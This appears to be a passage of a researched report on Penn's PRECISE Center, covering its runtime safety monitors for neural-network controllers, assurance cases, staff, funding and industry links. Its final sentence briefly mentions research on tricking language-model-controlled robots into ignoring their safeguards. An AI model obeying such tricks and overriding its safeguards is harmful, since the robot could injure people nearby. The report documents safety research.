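### Unfamiliar but safe

A machine can be safe even when its proof no longer applies. When an assumption failed, the simulated car still succeeded 18 percent of the time and the underwater vehicle 6 percent. These low rates mean the researchers had chosen assumptions that matter. Many other monitors flag any input that differs from the training data, which can be a much weaker sign of danger.

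In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart, changing gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the cart's motion looked very unlike the training data, yet the pole stayed up. An alarm for every unfamiliar input would have interrupted a working controller. In *Distribution Shift in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a poster on the same project, Lee and Lin argue that a system that abstains whenever conditions change ends up doing nothing. For an insulin pump, that could cause harm.

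Lin and colleagues therefore built a monitor that predicts whether the machine is about to break a stated safety rule. For a simulated version of the racing car, the rule was again to stay at least 0.3 meters from the walls. A second network takes the car's last five states and predicts the next five. The monitor subtracts 0.3 meters from the smallest predicted distance to a wall, so a predicted distance of 0.45 meters leaves 0.15 meters. Because the prediction may be wrong, the monitor raises an alarm unless the remaining distance exceeds a margin.

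The margin comes from conformal prediction, the technique behind TRAQ's sets of answers. The ordinary version sets the margin from past errors and assumes that new cases resemble old ones, which is exactly what fails in unfamiliar conditions. Lin and colleagues used an adaptive version, which changes the margin at every step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + 0.005\,(0.1 - e_t)$$

The margin covers a share $1-\delta_t$ of the errors recorded so far. If the latest error exceeds the margin, $e_t$ is 1, $\delta_t$ falls by 0.0045 and the margin tends to widen. Otherwise $e_t$ is 0, $\delta_t$ rises by 0.0005 and the margin can shrink. Nine successes raise $\delta_t$ as much as one miss lowers it, so in the long run about one error in ten exceeds the margin, whatever the data.

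This guarantee holds only as an average over time. In $T$ steps, the margin is guaranteed to suffice in only a fraction $0.9 - 21/T$ of them, or about 80 percent for $T=200$, the longest run in the racing-car test. Because crashes take up few steps, a monitor could meet the guarantee and still miss most crashes.

A wide margin also causes false alarms. Lin and colleagues added incremental learning to improve the predictions so that a narrower margin would be enough. The system saves stretches of driving that it predicted badly, groups similar ones and trains a new predictor for each group. It keeps the old predictors too, and at each moment uses whichever predictor's training data best match the current motion.

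In the table, the first figure is the share of violations the monitor caught, and the second is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Simulated condition | Prediction alone | With adaptive margin | With incremental learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, five rays missing | 48% / 100% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Racing car, heavy noise on the rays | 79% / 97% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
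| Car on a track with up to five others | 82% / 71% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

With five rays missing, a fault much like the one that made the real car crash, the adaptive margin alone still missed 44 percent of violations. Adding incremental learning improved detection, and alarms then came an average of 4.75 steps ahead, out of a possible five. But about a quarter of the alarms were false, and about two-fifths were false on the crowded track.

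Two features of the experiment would be hard to reproduce on a road. The extra training for missing lidar rays gave four-fifths of the weight to recorded crashes, which are easy to collect in a simulator. The monitor also received the car's exact position and a perfect map, but a real car with faulty lidar might also have an inaccurate position estimate.

Lee and Lin also describe a way to correct distorted inputs before the network uses them, so that the machine can keep acting. They report that this method recovers up to 14.21 percent of average accuracy.

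### Evidence that arrives after deployment

An assurance case for the racing car might claim that it will not hit a wall and cite the Verisig proof. The proof depends on the lidar rays returning true distances. Tests can support that condition for one hallway, but the next may have a glass door, and evidence about that can only come during operation. The University of Pennsylvania project page calls such evidence "dynamic". If confidence in the lidar fell below a threshold, the claim would lose its support and the car would have to slow down or stop. Engineers would still have to justify the threshold and show that stopping is safe.

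In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues argued that assurance practices remain too fragmented to support guarantees about whole systems. Researchers test how well perception withstands disturbances, count failures, prove properties of restricted models and detect violations at run time, but none of these results by itself implies that the whole system is safe. Errors can also arise where components interact. If a perception component misses a pedestrian, the planning software can reason correctly from an incomplete description of the scene. They propose an assurance case that links every claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence, so that experience in operation can strengthen or cancel the claim. The paper is a research agenda and does not test this proposal. It mainly concerns machines that use large general-purpose models, which are far bigger than the networks Verisig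 handled.

Zheng and colleagues also warn against merging proofs, statistics and field data into a single confidence score, because these differ in strength. Ruchkin, a co-author, had led the Penn work on confidence composition, which does produce a single number, but that number only estimates whether one particular proof applies. The 2021 paper also bounds the estimate's error by the sum of three terms: how often the machine is safe when it behaves outside the model, how often it is safe when an assumption fails, and how badly the monitors are calibrated to the assumptions. This is close to the explicit accounting that Zheng and colleagues ask for.

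This is only a partial reply, because Ruchkin and colleagues proved their error bounds for combining two monitors. They tested the method on two simulated machines with two assumptions each, far short of the 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence in DARPA's final target. The 2025 monitor does not extend the chain, because it treats the controller as a black box and uses no proof about it.

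## Who works with the center and who pays for it?

Combining a proof with a monitor and an assurance case takes people trained in several fields. The center's brochure lists ten faculty members, including Lee, and the control theorist Nikolai Matni had joined them by 2019. Three of the group began at Penn working for Lee. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), Oleg Sokolsky arrived as a research associate in 1998, Linh Thi Xuan Phan as a postdoc in 2009 and James Weimer as a postdoc in 2012.

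In its program for an industry day, the PRECISE Center (2019) summarizes what Lee's colleagues were working on:

| Field | Researchers | Work they presented in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods and runtime monitoring | Rajeev Alur, Oleg Sokolsky | Writing programs automatically from specifications; generating monitors from formal requirements |
| Control and autonomous vehicles | George Pappas, Rahul Mangharam, Nikolai Matni | Safe planning in unmapped places; testing cars on formally described traffic scenarios; control from camera images |
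| Machine learning | Osbert Bastani | Shields for learned controllers |
| Medical systems | James Weimer | Verifying autonomy in health care and cars |
| Real-time and distributed systems | Linh Thi Xuan Phan | Cloud computing with predictable timing; defenses against attacks |
| Software and hardware | Mayur Naik, Joseph Devietti | Finding security flaws as programmers change code; programs that repair their own performance bugs |

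Two of these projects show the benefits of this mixture. Matni argued that engineers usually know a machine's equations of motion, so a camera and its network need only estimate position. Engineers can then measure in tests how large the estimate's errors get, and use control theory to design a controller that stays safe for any error up to that size. Bastani, a machine-learning researcher, designed a shield that lets a learned controller act only while the machine can still recover to a safe position. Clark and colleagues, a group of flight-control engineers, had proposed much the same rule for aircraft in 2013.

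### The DARPA team

For the DARPA project, the University of Pennsylvania lists Lee, Alur, Pappas, Sokolsky, Weimer and Manfred Morari, another control specialist, along with three postdocs and six doctoral students. Among the junior researchers, Radoslav Ivanov wrote his doctoral thesis under Lee on combining sensor readings so that an attack on some sensors does not mislead the machine, then developed Verisig with Weimer, Alur, Pappas and Lee. Mahyar Fazlyab, a postdoc, bounded the outputs of neural networks using a kind of optimization common in control theory. Among the students, Kishor Jothimurugan worked on a language for specifying what a controller should learn, and Ramneet Kaur worked on assurance cases.

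Bastani is not on that list, though he co-supervised one of the students, Sangdon Park. Daniel Lee, a colleague named in the center's early job advertisement, is not on the later list either. Without them, the senior team came mainly from verification and control.

The team also included Nicola Bezzo and a doctoral student, Esen Yel, at the University of Virginia. Bezzo was a postdoc with Lee until the end of 2015. Lee was also an outside member of the committee for Yel's dissertation, which was about robots that predict whether they will stay safe and change their plans accordingly. Her topic fits a part of the DARPA project in which a vehicle would estimate its reachable states during a mission and replan its route. The Virginia group added expertise in robots, but it was hardly an independent check on Penn's work.

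### Arrivals and departures

By 2023, Penn Engineering counted Weimer, Justin Gottschlich and Christian Murphy as former members of the center's faculty. Weimer had moved to Vanderbilt, Penn's partner on the undersea vehicle, and Murphy to Swarthmore College. Gottschlich had founded the company Merly.ai.

Penn Engineering introduced two new members in the same article. Benjamin Lee, who came to Penn from Duke University in 2020, designs processors and studies how servers can share a limited supply of power. Mingmin Zhao arrived from MIT in January 2023 and uses wireless signals to monitor people's health without touching them. Neither specializes in proofs about neural networks. They and Insup Lee were planning a proposal about devices that compete for a person's attention. A phone, a watch and a self-driving car might each require a response at the same moment, and the researchers thought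 game theory could help coordinate them.

Many of Lee's former students and postdocs now run their own research groups. Ivanov went to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Miroslav Pajic to Duke and Yiannis Kantaros to Washington University in St. Louis. Others went to companies. BaekGyu Kim, whose thesis was about the pain pump's software, joined a Toyota research laboratory, and Andrew King, who had worked on medical systems assembled on demand, joined the self-driving-car company Zoox. Matni's separate list, *People*, includes a former doctoral student on the faculty at the University of Michigan and a former master's student at Waymo.

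### Sixty million dollars

Penn Engineering put the center's outside grants at more than $60 million over its first 15 years, or about $4 million a year. The money came from the Departments of Defense, Transportation and Energy, the National Science Foundation and industry. During that time the center supported on average more than 40 doctoral students and 12 postdocs, so the grants came to roughly $77,000 per person per year, before any spending on equipment.

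Penn Engineering did not break the total down by source, so the military's exact share is unknown, but it is substantial. Lee's $6 million Defense Department grant in 2020 equals about a tenth of the total. The Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA paid for the project that produced Verisig. In December 2023, Matni won an award from the Air Force's office for basic research for work on a statistical theory of learning to control machines. In PRECISE Center's *News* (2023), the center said the award recognized promise in "basic research of military relevance".

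This money influenced which problems the researchers worked on. For example, the underwater vehicle became a test case because DARPA's program included one. The PRECISE Center says in *Research Sponsors* that its findings do not necessarily reflect its sponsors' positions, but a funder can decide which questions get staff without influencing the conclusions.

Although the funding is military, the methods also apply to civilian systems. Verisig analyzes a network and a set of equations, whether they describe a drone or an insulin pump. DARPA was also not the only source of Lee's interest in learning from data. His curriculum vitae lists a 2007 book chapter on detecting network intrusions with machine learning, and a 2016 report with Sanjian Chen on data-driven control of blood glucose. These were side interests among his many publications, and DARPA's money probably turned one of them into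 a main line of research.

Civilian money has also supported large projects. Alur led a National Science Foundation center on automatic programming. In 2015 the student newspaper reported a $3 million grant to Lee for research on the "Internet of Things", meaning everyday devices connected to networks. The grant probably came from the foundation, which had announced a partnership on that subject a few weeks earlier.

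### Toyota and Intel

Companies appear in the center's records in many roles. Toyota, which has the longest documented relationship, has been a collaborator, a donor and an employer. Ken Butts, an engineer in its powertrain department, writes in the PRECISE Center brochure that he had worked with Penn on the design of embedded systems since 2005. He expected cars to depend increasingly on signals from other vehicles and from the road, which carmakers neither design nor control. He mostly praises the center's teaching, because Toyota had trouble finding students trained in both computing and control, and he does not name a Penn tool that Toyota used. Toyota also gave the center money for automotive research and hired at least one of its graduates.

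Intel was clearly a research and teaching partner, but it is less clear whether it also paid for the center's work on safe autonomy. Gottschlich, who led Intel's research on machine programming (having computers write or repair software), taught in Lee's 2019 course and later counted as one of the center's faculty. He thought anomaly detection had to improve a great deal before cars could safely drive without a person ready to take over. In the industry-day program, the center credits him with coordinating with Intel to fund research on assured machine learning. But his biography in the same program lists six universities as examples of places where he oversaw Intel's machine-learning projects, and Penn is not one of them.

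### Two industry days

The center has held industry days since 2013. The PRECISE Center's *"Safe AI" Conference* (2019), on 25 October, was one of them and had more than 90 people on its guest list. They included Neema, whose DARPA program was paying for Lee's project, and officials from the Air Force Research Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. Jian Chang and Sanjian Chen, who spoke for the Chinese company Alibaba, were former doctoral students of Lee's. Many other guests, from companies such as ExxonMobil, Comcast and Nasdaq, gave no talk, and their attendance shows at most that they were curious.

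The aerospace talks were the most useful for judging demand. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin warned of "a growing graveyard of autonomy technology". He argued that investors could not tell when an autonomous system was fit for its purpose because they lacked the information to weigh risks against benefits. He also doubted that existing assurance methods alone explained aviation's safety record, since conservatism and good human judgment had helped too. Cofer, the engineer with the taxiing aircraft, said that current methods could not certify machine learning, which essentially kept it out of safety-critical aircraft. Both companies wanted the kind of tools the center was developing, but neither speaker's summary mentions using them.

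Jack Weast of Mobileye, an Intel company, described a different approach. Mobileye had proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an open set of formal rules for safe driving that any automated car could follow. A verifier could try to prove that a car follows rules like these, whatever network drives it.

Five years later, the guests were more senior and the subjects broader. The PRECISE Center's *Schedule* for an event on 4 October 2024 lists a keynote on the European Union's AI Act by Dragoș Tudorache, one of the act's chief negotiators. Executives discussed AI in banking, newsrooms, data centers and patient care. None of the titles mentions verification, which had filled much of the 2019 program. Students presented their research in a poster session at lunch.

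The PRECISE Center's *PRECISE Industry Day 2024* (2024) lists Chase and Mayo among the sponsors, and executives from JPMorgan Chase and Mayo Clinic Platform spoke at the event. Such sponsors may not be paying for research. The center tells companies that their support lets engineers attend its events for free, and it offers the companies a chance to recruit students and show their technology.

### Advisers and mentors

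In January 2024 the center set up an industry advisory board to help its research reach products sooner. Penn Engineering named three members. The chairman, Aiman Abdel-Malek, runs Thirdwayv, which makes secure connections for medical devices. He was previously chief technology officer of Insulet, an insulin-pump maker, and his experience is the closest of the three to the center's traditional work. Dennis Ong works at Amazon Web Services. Richard Ou, a Penn graduate, heads Agorum, a marketplace for freelance workers. He was most enthusiastic about the commercial prospects of sensing people through Wi-Fi, which could track breathing and perhaps detect sleep apnea.

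One of the center's two links with Google is a mentorship, which Scheffler (2025) describes in *Empowering Futures*. Yun Liu, a Google research scientist, gave a talk at the center about bringing medical software into clinics. Shuo Li, the doctoral student who led the work on TRAQ, got in touch afterward, and they began regular calls about research and careers. Li did not have to tell his academic advisers, Lee and Bastani, what he and Liu discussed, which made it easier to ask for a second opinion. Li did two internships at Amazon Web Services and then took a job there. Scheffler does not report any funding from Google.

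The other link is a research paper by Li and the former postdoc Michele Caprio with David Stutz and Arnaud Doucet of Google DeepMind, announced in PRECISE Center's *News* (2025). They used conformal prediction to build a set of plausible probability distributions instead of a single one. This helps when even the correct answer is uncertain, for example when two doctors read the same scan differently. The method also separates uncertainty that more data could reduce from randomness that would remain. The center calls this a partnership with Google DeepMind, but the evidence is one paper with two of the company's researchers.

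Penn has published less news about the center since then. In May 2026, the newest story about the center on its site was from October 2025, when Penn Engineering (2025) described glasses that monitor a wearer's health by tracking blinks. The site listed no industry day for 2026.

### What has reached use?

The clearest product connected with the center is a wristband that detects strokes in hospital patients. Weimer co-founded the company behind it, Neuralert Technologies, as a Penn spin-out in 2019, and *Time* magazine listed the wristband among the best inventions of 2022. The wristband is evidence that a member of the center could turn medical research into a device, but not that a manufacturer has used Verisig, confidence composition or any of the center's other methods to assure a neural network.

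Lee also founded VitalCore Software in July 2021. The company shares its name with the center's system for monitoring networked medical devices. In 2020, the center and Penn's nursing school began working with Hillrom, a medical-device company, on technical solutions for health care problems, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn Engineering and Nursing School*. Both ventures continue the medical work that came before the turn to learned components. The best-documented recognition from a regulator also relates to that medical work. In April 2010, the FDA listed Lee's infusion-pump project as part of its effort to make such pumps safer.

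The center claims more industrial use of its work on learned components than it documents. PRECISE Center's *About* says the center's tools and expertise are "helping industries" gain full confidence in their autonomous systems, but it names no company. Northrop Grumman's undersea vehicle comes closest to industrial use, but that was a trial within a research program. Gottschlich's biography, by contrast, names BMW, Intel and Stanford as adopters of a measure for judging anomaly detectors that he had developed with colleagues elsewhere. No comparable list is public for Verisig or the center's monitors. Companies may use them privately, since defense contractors and device makers seldom publish their internal methods, but there is little public evidence that they do.

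### A neighbor for the rest of AI

Penn has a second center for AI safety, ASSET (AI-Enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable, and Trustworthy), whose founding director is Alur. It aims to help designers guarantee that AI-enabled systems do what they were built for, and to enable users to trust them. The Daily Pennsylvanian reported on the center when Penn's engineering school joined the AI Alliance, an industry and university group that includes Intel and IBM.

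That aim includes software that doesn't control a physical machine, so a method for explaining why a model rejected a loan application would belong at ASSET. Phan's work on whether a computer can deliver a command on time belongs at PRECISE. In 2024 PRECISE listed its main areas as system modeling and verification, machine learning, and networked medical devices.

In practice the two centers overlap. Alur has worked in both, and TRAQ, a method for chatbots, came from PRECISE. ASSET has publicized research on tricking robots controlled by language models into ignoring their safeguards, a problem for both centers because such a robot could be made to hit someone.
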